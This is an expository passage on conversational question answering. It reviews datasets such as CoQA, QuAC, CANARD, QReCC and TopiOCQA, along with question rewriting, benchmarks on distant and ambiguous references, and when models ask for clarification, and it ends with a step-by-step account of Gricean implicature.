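Three more people answered the questions used in evaluation. This was awkward because each question depends on the answers before it. If the original answerer had replied "a Republican candidate" instead of naming Cuccinelli, nobody would have then asked about his party. Reddy and colleagues therefore showed each new answerer the original answer before the next question.

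Questioners who can see the text already know the answers to their questions. Choi, He and colleagues (2018) wanted questions from people who were trying to learn something, so in *QuAC*, their dataset of about 98,000 questions, the "student" who asks sees only the title of a section of a Wikipedia article and the article's opening paragraph. The "teacher" can read the whole section, answers by copying a stretch of it, and indicates whether the student should pursue the subject further.

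In one QuAC dialogue, a student asks about the origin of Daffy Duck and learns that he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*. The next question is "What was he like in that episode?", where "he" refers to the subject of the article and "that episode" refers to the cartoon from the previous answer. The student then asks whether Daffy was the star, learns that he was not, and asks who was, but the answer isn't in the section. About 20% of QuAC's questions have no answer in the text, compared with 1.3% of CoQA's.

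Choi and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand and found that 86 depended on context. Some referred to the subject of the article, some to a person or event from earlier in the dialogue, and some to both. A system often needs only the article's title to work out a reference to its subject, so fewer than 86 of the questions require it to follow the conversation.

### Scoring answers by shared words

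Answers in ordinary language rarely match the key exactly. Both datasets therefore use word-overlap F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the key. Recall R is the share of words in the key that also occur in the system's answer. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the key is "Terry McAuliffe" and a system answers "the Democrat Terry McAuliffe". CoQA's scoring ignores "the", which leaves three words, two of which are in the key. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, usually written as 80. When there are several human answers, the scorer uses the one that matches best.

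The measure is convenient, but it compares words rather than meanings. Reddy and colleagues mention the question "did Jenny like her new room?", which one person answered with "yes" and another with "she loved it". Both answers are right, but each scores 0 against the other because they share no words. An answer based on a wrong link can also earn credit. If the correct answer is "a Republican candidate", then "a Democratic candidate" scores 50.

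The human baseline on CoQA, 88.8, is the average score people get when the scorer compares their answers with other people's. Some of the 11.2 points people lose come from differences in wording, and others come from real disagreements.

### What the questions require

Reddy and colleagues classified 150 CoQA questions by hand according to how they depended on the conversation. Of these, 49.7% contained an explicit coreference marker, such as "he" or "it". Another 19.8% depended on earlier turns without such a marker, often because of ellipsis, as in "Where?". The remaining 30.5% could be understood on their own.

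Reddy and colleagues also classified the same questions by how they relate to the passage. Of these, 29.8% shared an important word with the text that supports the answer, and 43.0% paraphrased that text. The other 27.2% had no such cues and were labelled "pragmatics". In one example, a passage describes a man who "dropped his feet with the lithe softness of a cat", and the question is whether he was loud and boisterous. In another, a girl finds a noodle that looks like a stick man, decides to keep "him" and names him Joey, and the question is whether Joey is male or female.

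CoQA's label for the 27.2% covers common sense and presupposition, so it is much wider than implicature. For example, a reader can tell by common sense that people who walk like cats are not boisterous, without asking why the writer chose those words. The 27.2% therefore does not measure how often CoQA requires readers to work out what someone implied.

Follow-up questions were not consistently harder than standalone ones for the first systems. The best system scored 70.9 on the standalone questions in the sample, 63.4 on those with explicit coreference and 70.6 on those with implicit coreference. The runner-up did better on questions that depended on earlier turns, scoring 58.8 on standalone questions, 66.7 with explicit coreference and 65.3 with implicit coreference. The sample has only about 30 questions with implicit coreference, too few to say much about differences of this size.

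### Reaching the human score

The best of these first systems scored 65.4 overall, 23.4 points below people. It copied answers from the passage and could also answer "yes" or "no". Adding those two options raised its score by 12.8 points, so progress on CoQA can come from handling the format of the answers.

Scores rose quickly once researchers started using BERT, a language model released in November 2018. On the leaderboard on Stanford NLP's *CoQA* website, the first entry to beat the human score of 88.8 was a Microsoft system that combined several models. It scored 89.4 on 29 March 2019, about seven months after the dataset came out. The team's best single model scored 87.8, and no single model passed the human score until that September. The highest score is 90.7, which one team reached in September 2019 and another matched in April 2020. Microsoft's *Machine Reading Systems Are Becoming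 More Conversational*, which announced the March result, still calls reading comprehension in general an unsolved problem.

A score of 89.4 means that the system's answers shared slightly more words with people's answers than people's answers shared with one another. Training on more than 100,000 examples helps raise this overlap because the system learns how CoQA's workers like to phrase answers. The score does not measure how often the system worked out who "he" was.

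### Taking the history away

A more direct test is to remove the earlier turns and see how much the score falls. Reddy and colleagues did this with their own systems and with people. Choi and colleagues did it with BiDAF++, a strong reading system of the time, and Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, ran the same system on CoQA. These are the F1 scores:

| Reader and questions | No history | One turn | Two turns | More |
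|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2018 system of Reddy and colleagues, CoQA | 62.7 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 64.5 (all turns) |
| BiDAF++, CoQA | 63.4 | | | 69.2 (three turns) |
| BiDAF++, QuAC | 50.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 59.5 (three turns) |
| People, CoQA questions of one or two words | 19.9 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 86.4 (all turns) |

People could hardly answer the short questions without the history, whereas the systems lost only 4 to 10 points. The comparison is not quite fair because the systems' scores cover all questions, including many that stand alone. But if about 70% of CoQA's questions depend on earlier turns, a loss of 4.5 points is surprisingly small.

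One reason is probably that a passage often leaves few candidate answers. If it names only one man, a system can answer "What was his name?" without the earlier conversation. A system can also guess yes-no answers, which make up about a fifth of the answers in CoQA.

Conversation history can also help even when a model doesn't resolve any references. In both datasets, questions tend to follow the order of the text, so the next answer is often near the last one. Choi and colleagues tested a baseline that ignored the question and picked a part of the text based on where the previous answer had been. It scored 31.5 on QuAC, compared with 22.5 for always replying that there is no answer. BiDAF++ received the text with the previous answers marked, so some of its gain may have come from their location, though location alone was clearly not enough to reach 60.

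More history does not always help. The best 2018 system on CoQA did worse with all the turns than with two. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general trade-off, in which a system loses the context with too few turns and takes in irrelevant details with too many. Several of the studies it reviews also settled on two turns, though others settled on five or six. People did nearly as well with two turns as with the whole conversation, at least on very short questions. References that reach many turns back are less common and need separate tests.

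Yatskar compared the two datasets by labelling questions about 50 texts from each. In CoQA, 72.0% of the questions asked for more detail about the current topic and 21.6% shifted to another. In QuAC, the figures were 55.3% and 35.4%. CoQA's conversations touched on 63.3% of the sentences in the text, and QuAC's on only 28.4%. This difference makes sense, since CoQA's questioners can see the passage and work through it sentence by sentence. Both datasets had almost no requests to clarify an earlier question.

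Systems trained on one dataset did badly on the other. BiDAF++ scored 60.6 on QuAC's development questions after training on QuAC, but 31.2 after training on CoQA, about the same as the baseline that ignores the question. Its score on CoQA fell from 67.6 to 29.1 when it was trained on QuAC instead. Part of the drop is due to format, because QuAC's answers average about 15 words and CoQA's fewer than three. Still, a system that had learned to resolve references in general should have kept more of its score. Training on one dataset before the other helped a little, adding 2.7 points on QuAC and 0.4 on CoQA.

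### Rewriting a question so that it stands alone

CoQA and QuAC give the system the right text, but a search assistant has to find it first, and a search engine can't do that from a follow-up like "Where?" alone. One solution, called question rewriting, is to turn each follow-up into a question that makes sense by itself and pass that to an ordinary search engine. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering questions in conversations, still describes this as a dominant approach.

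In 2019, Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber, in *Can You Unpack That?*, defined the task and built a dataset for it, called CANARD. Let H be the conversation so far and qₘ the next question. A rewrite q′ₘ is valid if a correct answer to q′ₘ by itself is also a correct answer to qₘ in the context of H. Their main example is a conversation about the singer Anna Vissi:

| Original question | Rewritten question | Answer |
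|---|---|---|
| What happened in 1983? | What happened to Anna Vissi in 1983? | She married the composer Nikos Karvelas |
| Did they have any children? | Did Anna Vissi and Nikos Karvelas have any children together? | She gave birth to her daughter Sofia |
| Did she have any other children? | Did Anna Vissi have any other children than her daughter Sofia? | I don't know |

The last rewrite takes two steps. First, "she" could grammatically refer to Sofia, who was named more recently, but a newborn has no children, so it must refer to Vissi. Second, "other" means other than Sofia, the child from the previous answer. A rewriter that skips the second step produces "Did Anna Vissi have any children?", and the correct answer, yes, tells the user nothing new. "Other" is closer to anaphora than to the scalar implicature that Elgohary and colleagues say it adds, because it points back to Sofia and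 does not suggest that some stronger statement is false.

CANARD contains crowdworkers' rewrites of 40,527 questions from QuAC. The workers were told to change as little as possible and to avoid pronouns. Elgohary and colleagues rejected 19.9% of the submissions. When they checked 50 of the final rewrites, the references were right in all of them, but only 90% could be understood without the conversation.

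They also tried a program that replaces the first pronoun in each question with the title of the article. Only about a third of its rewrites closely resembled the human ones. A neural network trained on CANARD did somewhat better but tended to end its rewrites too soon. It turned one question into "How many games did Ozzie Smith win?", but the person wanted to know how many games his team, the Cardinals, had won while he played for them. When a question asked about works "other than those 3", its rewrite left out two of the three titles.

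### From rewriting to search

Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting*, tested how rewriting questions affects search. Their dataset, QReCC, has about 80,000 questions in 14,000 conversations, and a system has to find the answers in 54 million passages from the web. Some of the questions came from QuAC, where rewriting mostly means replacing pronouns. To get more ellipsis, the researchers had people start with ordinary search questions and write follow-ups that leave words out.

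In a conversation about yoga, "Does it help in reducing stress?" needs "it" replaced with "yoga", while "What are some of the main types?" needs "of yoga" added. Across the dataset, 52% of questions needed a replacement, 38% needed only an addition, and about 9% needed no change.

This matters because a program that finds coreferring expressions can handle only the first kind. Anantha and colleagues compared the Google results for machine rewrites with those for human rewrites of the same questions. The top ten results overlapped by 56.1% for a coreference program and by 83.2% for their best rewriter, which could also add words. The results for two human rewrites overlapped by 87.2%. Of all the measures they tried, this overlap agreed best with people's judgements of whether a rewrite was correct.

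They then used each version of the question to search the 54 million passages:

| Question used for the search | Relevant passage among the top ten | F1 of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1% | 9.1 |
| Machine rewrite | 26.5% | 19.1 |
| Human rewrite | 32.8% | 21.8 |

Rewriting the questions roughly quadrupled the search's success rate, and machine rewrites achieved most of the improvement that human rewrites did. But even with human rewrites, the search failed to find a relevant passage about two-thirds of the time, presumably for reasons other than an unclear reference. Rewriting also helped when the system was given the right passage without searching, with machine rewrites raising F1 from 17.2 to 32.3, so the program that reads the passage also needs the missing words.

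### Changing the topic

Most of QReCC's conversations stay close to one topic. *TopiOCQA* (2021) introduced conversations that move between topics, with each Wikipedia article counting as a topic. The person answering could follow links from one article to another, and the questioner could see the titles of the articles visited. The dataset has 3,920 conversations, each with about 13 questions and four topics. In 28% of turns, the answer is in a different article from the previous answer.

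In a conversation about Mariah Carey, for example, the questioner asks for one of her famous songs and is told "Oh Santa!". The next question, "How was it received?", is about the song, so the system needs the song's article. "Is she married?" and "To whom?" are about Carey, so it needs to return to hers. A system that always searched the last article would miss both switches, and one that always added Carey's name to the query would search for how she was received instead of how the song was.

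The dataset has no human rewrites, so the researchers trained a rewriter on QReCC. They compared its questions with two alternatives, using the original question alone and using the entire conversation as the query. They tried each with two search methods. One was keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other was a neural search model trained on TopiOCQA. The figures show how often the right passage was among the top 20:

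| Search method | Original question | Whole conversation | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 6.0% | 22.5% | 33.0% |
| Trained neural search | 10.0% | 67.0% | 49.3% |

Keyword search works better with a short rewrite of the question than with the whole conversation, which contains distracting extra words. The neural model can learn which parts of the conversation matter, and it does better without the rewriter. However, the neural model was trained on these conversations and the rewriter was not, so the comparison does not show that rewriting is a worse method in general. The best complete system used the whole conversation and reached an F1 of 55.8, compared with 70.0 for people.

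Later models handle changes of topic better. *CompCQR* (2026), which generates search queries using language models without special training, reports that GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better on turns that switched topic than on other turns, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) uses TopiOCQA to test directly whether a model can link a question to earlier messages. Besides answering, the model has to decide whether the question starts a new topic and list the earlier messages relevant to it.

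### How a wrong rewrite misleads the search

In another TopiOCQA conversation, about a Harry Potter book, someone asks for the real name of Harry's nemesis and gets the answer "Tom Marvolo Riddle". The next question is "what are his magical strengths?" The rewriter turned this into a question about the strengths of Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster, who was mentioned earlier in the conversation. It correctly rewrote "he" as Riddle in the following question, but then repeated its mistake, producing a question about how Dumbledore is related to the Gaunts, who are Riddle's family.

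An unresolved "his" gives a search engine too little information, but a wrong name makes it return passages about the wrong person. A search for Dumbledore's magical strengths will find good passages about Dumbledore, even if the user meant someone else. If the program that writes the answer receives only the rewritten question, it has no way to detect the mistake and may give a true answer about the wrong person.

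Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, measured this kind of damage in fact-checking. Their system takes a claim from a conversation, searches Wikipedia for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Replacing the pronouns in the claims with names raised the share of relevant evidence found in the first stage of the search from 73.9% to 76.5%. But the average F1 of the final verdicts, which here counts correct verdicts instead of shared words, fell from 22.6 to 20.7.

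When the researchers supplied the right evidence directly, replacing pronouns raised verdict scores slightly, from 61.1 to 61.9. The harm therefore came from combining rewritten claims with imperfect search results. Park and Zubiaga point to an earlier study of the same dataset, in which wrong links led systems to similar-looking sentences in the wrong article.

To fix this, they checked each rewrite before using it. A separate model estimates whether the rewrite follows from the original claim and its conversation, and vice versa. If the combined score is too low, the system keeps the original claim, pronouns included. This check accepted 46.6% of the rewrites for the verdict stage and raised the final score to 23.2, only 0.6 points better than not rewriting at all. All these scores are low, partly because the system used just one retrieved passage as evidence, but the result suggests that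 leaving a pronoun alone is sometimes safer than guessing what it refers to.

### How much of the problem is reference

Even after a good rewrite, later questions are harder to search for than opening ones. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had people hold 110 conversations with a live retrieval-augmented generation system, which searches for passages and writes an answer from them. In one of their examples, a user asks who runs Apple, is told "Tim Cook" and then types "its address?" The system has to link "its" to the company in the question, not the person in the answer.

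With all three search methods, rewriting worked better than searching with the last message alone. With the best method, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages among the top five from 49% to 52%. Searching with the whole conversation did worse than searching with the last message, and often returned the same passages repeatedly. Unlike the neural search in TopiOCQA, these methods were not trained on the conversations.

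Even after rewriting, the best method found 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones. Unresolved references explain little of that gap, since the method found only 48% for later questions that did not depend on the conversation, compared with 42% for those that did. The conversations were designed to need new passages as they went on, which probably made later searches harder regardless of wording.

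*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) analyzes another system on the same benchmark and reports that in 85.7% of the system's worst cases, no relevant passage was in the top ten results. These cases were most common after the fifth turn, which the paper takes as a sign that rewriting gets harder as conversations grow. It also cites messy text in some of the document collections as a cause, and its figures do not separate the two.

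In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) separated some of the causes by asking the same questions in different ways. They took 750 questions that require combining several facts and split each into clues. A simulated user revealed one clue per turn, and later clues could refer back with phrases such as "that film". The researchers ran 1.5 million conversations with ten language models and compared the answers with answers to the original, complete questions.

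No rewriter was involved, so the search used either all the user's messages or only the latest. Across seven search methods, spreading the question over several turns lowered F1 by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the messages and 16.3% when it used only the latest. Keyword search, though, lost less with the latest message alone. The models also lost 17% when they answered without any search, so bad queries cannot fully explain the drop.

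In some systems, much of the drop in performance came from rewording the question as a list of clues, even when the user gave the whole list at once. In others, the search found the right evidence over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to combine it. Repeating the earlier clues nearly closed the gap for some search methods, but not all.

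## Resolving distant and ambiguous references in long conversations

In longer conversations, the right referent may be many turns back, with a more recent candidate in between, or the context may not settle which referent is meant. High scores on tests like CoQA are weak evidence that a system can handle either case, because most references in those tests reach back only a turn or two.

A long document need not contain any long-range references, as *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) points out. The paper describes a competition for programs that group coreferring expressions. The organisers added datasets chosen for entities that recur over long stretches of text. A test on dialogue also needs to be deliberately designed to include distant references.

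### A distant referent behind a recent one

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified six recurring kinds of mistake in failed conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, then wrote 209 new dialogues in Chinese to provoke them. In 35 of these, the user introduces a rule or an object early on, changes the subject, brings in a similar rule or object near the end, and then asks a very short question about the first one.

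Early in one dialogue, a user sorting customer-service tickets explains that refund tickets with evidence attached take a strict route, into a dispute queue where a person must review them. After about a dozen turns about other tickets, the user mentions a ticket for resubmitting documents, which takes the ordinary route, and asks, "Does it still go that way?" The right answer is yes, because "it" is the refund ticket and "that way" is the strict route. A model that links "it" to the document ticket will confirm the ordinary route, which is correct for that ticket but might lead the user to let disputed refunds skip the review.

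Another dialogue, about handing over equipment, ends with a question that is ambiguous in two ways. The user's first message sets a convention that, before formal acceptance, asking whether a unit "needs it" means asking whether someone should cross-check its three acceptance records. Later the user adds a vacuum pump to the handover list. Near the end, the user adds an old fixture to a separate log and asks whether two other items need a temporary label. The user then asks, "Does the unit that was added later need it too?" The convention suggests that the user means the pump and the record check, but the recent turns suggest the fixture and a label. In Chinese, the question has no word for "it", so the reader has to infer both which unit the user means and what it might need.

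Ye and colleagues say the referent is more than 20 turns back. That count presumably includes the assistant's replies, since these dialogues have only 18 to 21 user messages. They gave every model the same conversation history, including the assistant's earlier replies.

Each dialogue has three to five scoring items with different weights, judged by three language models. Choosing the wrong entity sets the whole score to zero. Otherwise the score is

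(total weight of the items the answer satisfies) / (total weight of all items)

Grok 4.5 had the highest average score, 78.0%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.9%, and the weakest of the 22 configurations scored 20.8%. The scores include partial credit, and an answer with the right entity can still lose marks for missing details, so Grok must have chosen the right entity in at least 78.0% of its answers.

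Five models ran with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised all five scores, by 3.6 points (Kimi K2.5) to 12.5 points (Qwen 3.6 Plus), but the best of the five still scored only 66.0%.

Ye and colleagues attribute the errors to models favoring recent, plausible entities. Forgetting seems a less likely cause, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 92.0% on another part of the benchmark where it had to identify objects by attributes scattered through a long dialogue. (That part does not take away all credit for one wrong choice, so the two scores are not directly comparable.) The paper does not report scores on the same dialogues with the recent candidate removed, which would be the clearest evidence for a recency effect.

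The scores also don't measure everyday error rates. The researchers selected the 35 dialogues from 700 candidates, partly because they were difficult for models and results varied between models, and discarded those with a weak distractor. In a separate sample of 1,875 real conversations that a filter had flagged as probably faulty, 643 had one of the six kinds of mistake as their worst problem, and reference errors were the second most common kind. Real users do encounter these errors, but we can't tell how often from a sample of suspected failures.

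The test has no human baseline either, which matters because a person who has just answered two questions about labels could easily assume the question about the added unit is also about labels. The researchers removed candidates with ambiguous referents and checked that each answer follows from the dialogue, but most people could still miss an answer that depends on a convention set 18 messages earlier. Some responses that the test counts as recency errors may be reasonable readings of badly phrased questions.

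### Words that are missing altogether

The question about the pump is hard partly because of ellipsis. Ma, Tao and Guo (2025), in *C3*, compared ellipsis with coreference in spoken dialogue models, which take in speech and reply in speech. They tested ten models in English and eight of them in Chinese. For each phenomenon, the models had to notice it and, in separate items, work out the missing content after being told it was there. These are average accuracies:

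| Task | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a coreference | 69.6% | 56.4% |
| Say what the pronoun refers to | 52.2% | 17.0% |
| Notice that words are missing | 8.6% | 38.7% |
| Supply the missing words | 9.0% | 3.8% |

GPT-4o-Audio-Preview resolved 86.9% of the English pronouns but completed only 18.6% of the English sentences with missing words. In Chinese, it detected 82.9% of the gaps and filled 5.7% of them correctly. Ma and colleagues suggest that pronouns are easier because they mark where something belongs and their antecedents can be copied. With an ellipsis, the model must find the gap and produce words that are not in the sentence.

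These results probably exaggerate the difficulty. Restoring a full sentence is more like a grammar exercise than a conversation, and Ben could answer "And the wallet?" without being able to say which words Ana left out. The Chinese ellipsis scores are also based on only 70 items. Still, the contrast is relevant to the Chinese dialogues about tickets and pumps. In recorded conversations, Ma and colleagues measured a dropped-subject rate of 16.5% in Chinese and 2.4% in English, so a model's score on *Hy-MultiTurn* might not carry over to an English version.

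### When the old topic should be dropped

A model that always searched further back would do better on the refund tickets but worse in many ordinary conversations, because people also change the subject. *Beyond Continuity*, by researchers at Netflix, measures the opposite mistake, which is relying on earlier messages that are no longer relevant. The researchers joined the opening of one conversation to the opening of another, so the exact turn where the topic changes is known and nothing before it is relevant. They used TopiOCQA's factual questions and a set of casual chats between people playing assigned characters.

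They report an F1 score for detecting changes of topic, which is high only if a model catches most changes and raises few false alarms. They also report the over-carry rate, which should be low and is the share of topic changes at which the model lists at least one earlier message as relevant.

| Model | Factual questions: F1 | Over-carry | Casual chat: F1 | Over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.3 | 0.3% | 76.3 | 30.9% |
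| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 0.2% | 61.8 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.2 | 44.6% | 81.2 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 88.2% | 54.8 | 94.5% |

GPT-4o-mini was better than o3 at detecting topic changes in casual chat, yet it listed old messages as relevant every time. Recognizing a new topic and setting the old one aside are apparently separate skills. Opening the new topic with a phrase such as "switching gears" raised Llama's F1 on casual chat from 54.8 to 77.4 but hardly changed its over-carry rate.

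Most models also had lower F1 scores when the topic changed later in the conversation, though the scores of reasoning models such as o3 declined less. Part of the decline may come from false positives, because each conversation in this experiment had one topic change, and a later change leaves more earlier turns at which a model can wrongly report one. This lowers F1 even if the model is no worse at detecting changes. However, the researchers note that GPT-4o also missed more of the late changes.

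The abrupt joins make the task more clear-cut than real conversation, where a new request often keeps part of the old topic. The paper also measures only which messages a model lists, not whether its answers get worse. A model might list an irrelevant message but ignore it when answering.

### When two candidates fit

The designers of all these dialogues had one right reading in mind. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tests what models do when there isn't one. The conversation contains a sentence about each of several things, and the user asks a question such as "Why can it fly?" If the things are a helicopter and a drum, common sense is enough to tell that "it" means the helicopter. If there is also an owl, "it" could mean either the helicopter or the owl.

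They wrote 52 clear cases and 227 with two possible referents, in five languages, and sorted the replies of five models into plain answers, hedges ("If you mean the owl ..."), questions about which one the user means, and refusals. On the ambiguous cases, asking always counted as correct. A hedge counted if it named at least one of the referents, and a plain answer counted only if it covered both.

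All the models were correct on at least 90% of the clear cases. On the ambiguous ones in English, GPT-4o was correct 81.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 75.8%, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B were correct only about 14% of the time. Across all languages and models, 77.7% of the replies were plain answers. The models that did well succeeded largely by hedging or covering both candidates. Qwen3 hedged in 41.1% of cases and asked for clarification in only 8.0%, while GPT-4o hedged in 35.1% and asked in 4.8%.

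The better behaviour mostly disappeared when the user added "Respond in simple language". Plain answers then made up 97.0% of replies, and GPT-4o's English score fell from 81.1% to 18.1%. Someone who needs simple language, such as a child or an English learner, would therefore be less likely to find out that the question had two answers.

Telling GPT-4o to try resolving the ambiguity with common sense first, and to ask for clarification if that failed, also lowered its score, to 44.5%. The score fell because about half the time the model chose one flying thing and ignored the other, even though it correctly identified each of them when asked separately.

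The order in which things were mentioned also affected the models' choices. Ellinger and Groh tried every order in English, so a model with no preference would choose each of the three positions a third of the time. Llama chose the last thing mentioned 46.7% of the time, the first 35.9% and the middle one 17.4%. GPT-4o showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This is partly a recency effect, but a simple preference for recent things would not favor the first position over the middle one.

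Training can change this habit. Ellinger and Groh trained Llama on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, using only questions about flying. Its score on ambiguous questions that weren't about flying rose from 13.5% to 96.5%, but 60.0% of its replies were now requests for clarification. It also asked for clarification and hedged far more when the reference was clear, as when a user hears about a helicopter and a drum and asks why "it" can fly. Users would find this more tiresome, but the model's score on clear questions barely changed because the scoring never penalises requests for clarification.

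### Does noticing ambiguity cost accuracy?

In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) studied this side effect using 1,930 English sentences from an existing dataset, each with two people and a pronoun. In about half, the verb's meaning favours one person as the pronoun's referent, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." In the others, either person fits, as in "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him."

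The researchers varied the prompt. Sometimes the model got only the sentence and a question about it. At other times it could reply "Ambiguous", and the researchers tried different wordings to encourage it to consider that reply.

| Reader and prompt | Right person in clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed in unclear ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
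| GPT-4o, "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved ...?" | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, may answer "Ambiguous" | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| o3, may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |

No prompt produced high scores in both columns. With the "Wait" prompt, GPT-4o caught nearly all the ambiguous sentences only because it labelled nearly every sentence ambiguous. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models used that label and did much less to improve how accurately they applied it. GPT-4o still showed some ability to tell the sentences apart with the plainer prompt, applying the label to 83.4% of the ambiguous sentences and at most 58.1% of the clear ones.

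People's scores are much higher, but they were graded by a more generous rule. They chose from five options: definitely the first person, probably the first, mostly ambiguous, probably the second and definitely the second. In clear sentences, "probably" the right person counted as correct. In unclear ones, "probably" either person counted as noticing the ambiguity. Someone who chose a "probably" option for every sentence could therefore have scored 100% in both columns, whereas the models that could answer "Ambiguous" had to give either a name or that word.

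A fairer comparison would count only "definitely" answers as naming someone. By that standard, people were right in 50.9% of the clear sentences and noticed 78.5% of the ambiguous ones, fairly close to GPT-4o's 41.9% and 83.4%. The study therefore shows a trade-off for the models but does not establish that people avoid it. Shore and colleagues acknowledge that many of the "clear" sentences only lean one way, so a reader who hesitates over them is not obviously wrong.

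Gender affected the models' answers more than people's, and this difference is harder to explain away. When Shore and colleagues gave the models the same five options, GPT-4o gave the expected answer in 52.3% of clear sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women. Llama had a similar gap, but people's scores differed by less than four points. Since the sentences follow the same templates, something other than grammar must be affecting the models' choices.

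Shore and colleagues suspect that the trade-off comes from how developers train and score models. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy. They did not test this explanation, but the behavior of the Llama model trained on questions about flying at least fits it. That model started asking clarifying questions once its training rewarded them, then asked too many because almost none of its training examples were clear cases.

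### When asking is the better answer

A person who walks into a room full of jackets and says "What size is that jacket?" should expect to be asked which one. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) use this example in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, which weighs the benefit of a clarifying question against a penalty for asking it. In their test, built from shopping dialogues, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. If two jackets are equally likely to be the one meant, guessing earns 0 points on average, while asking which one and then answering correctly earns 0.9.

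The same reasoning works with other values. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, G the value of a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of asking. Guessing is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If the user's reply will settle the matter, asking is worth G − c. Asking is therefore better when

c < (1 − p)(G + L)

With the values from the shopping test, a model should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. But only one object fits in 1,701 of the 2,483 test cases, so a model that always asked would do so unnecessarily in over two-thirds of them. These cases are easy to recognise in the test because the model receives a list of the possible objects. In an ordinary conversation, it would first have to notice that there was more than one candidate.

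The loss L varies most from one conversation to another. Someone who gets an explanation of helicopters instead of owls can ask again. A clerk who sends a disputed refund down the ordinary route may not discover the mistake until the customer complains, so a model that is 90% sure what "it" means should probably still check. The model can also answer both readings, an option the formula leaves out. For example, "Refund tickets still go to manual review; the document ticket takes the ordinary route" covers both in one sentence and saves the user a turn. This works for two candidates with short answers, but not when there are many candidates, as with a room full of jackets.

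A model also has to ask the right questions and stop at the right time. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gave models ambiguous requests and a simulated user with a hidden intention. They scored whole conversations, deducting points for length, for questions that did not separate the possible meanings, and for asking more questions once the meaning was clear. Models with similar final accuracy differed considerably in how efficiently they reached an answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the decision to ask from the answer that follows, and concludes that the bottleneck is still answering correctly after the user replies.

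Most of the tests described so far cannot give credit for a good clarifying question, because their answer keys contain only answers. On the refund ticket, a model that asked "Do you mean the refund tickets?" would presumably score zero for not committing to the right entity, though a real help desk user might prefer that reply.

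## How an indirect answer comes to imply something

A listener can resolve every reference in a reply and still not have an answer. Once Ana knows that "he" is Leo, she knows where Leo spent the day, but she asked whether he took the keys. Grice described a general pattern of reasoning that listeners can use to infer the answer. The speaker has said one thing, and the listener has no reason to think he has stopped cooperating. He could be cooperating only if he also believed a second thing. He knows the listener can work this out and does nothing to stop the listener from drawing that conclusion, so he has implicated the second thing.

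### Three answers, step by step

Applied to "He was at the office all day", the pattern goes like this:

1. Ben said that Leo was at the office all day.
2. Ana had asked whether Leo took the keys. Taken literally, Ben's sentence is neither a yes nor a no.
3. Ben has shown no sign of changing the subject or refusing to answer, so Ana assumes that he means his sentence to help with her question.
4. The keys were at home that day, and nobody can pick up keys at home while sitting in an office. Ben can expect Ana to know both facts.
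5. Together with what Ben said, these facts entail that Leo did not take the keys. If Ben believes this, his reply makes sense as an answer.
6. Ben could see that Ana would get this far, and he let her. He has therefore implicated "no".

Ana does not always need to know the background fact in advance. In one of Allott's examples, Benjamin offers Amelia a glass of Chilean red and she replies, "I don't drink cheap wine." Benjamin may have had no opinion about the price, but her reply works as a refusal only if she thinks the wine is cheap, so he learns both that she is refusing and that she thinks it is cheap. Relevance theorists call the assumption that the wine is cheap an implicated premise and the refusal an implicated conclusion. Similarly, if Ana did not know where the keys had been, she could infer from Ben's reply that they were not at the office.

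What an indirect answer implies depends as much on the question as on the facts. If Ana had asked whether Leo had found time to finish his report, the same sentence would suggest "probably".

The step from "some" to "not all" needs much less knowledge of the world, but it needs an assumption about Ben:

1. Ben said that some of the cards are still in the wallet, which is true even if all of them are.
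2. He could have said "all", which is just as short and more informative, and Ana would want to know if any cards were missing.
3. If he had believed that all the cards were there, he should have said so. So he does not believe it.
4. He has looked through the wallet, so he has a definite belief one way or the other.
5. He therefore believes that not all the cards are there.

Linguists call step 4 the competence assumption. Without it, Ana has to stop at step 3, where Ben may simply not know.

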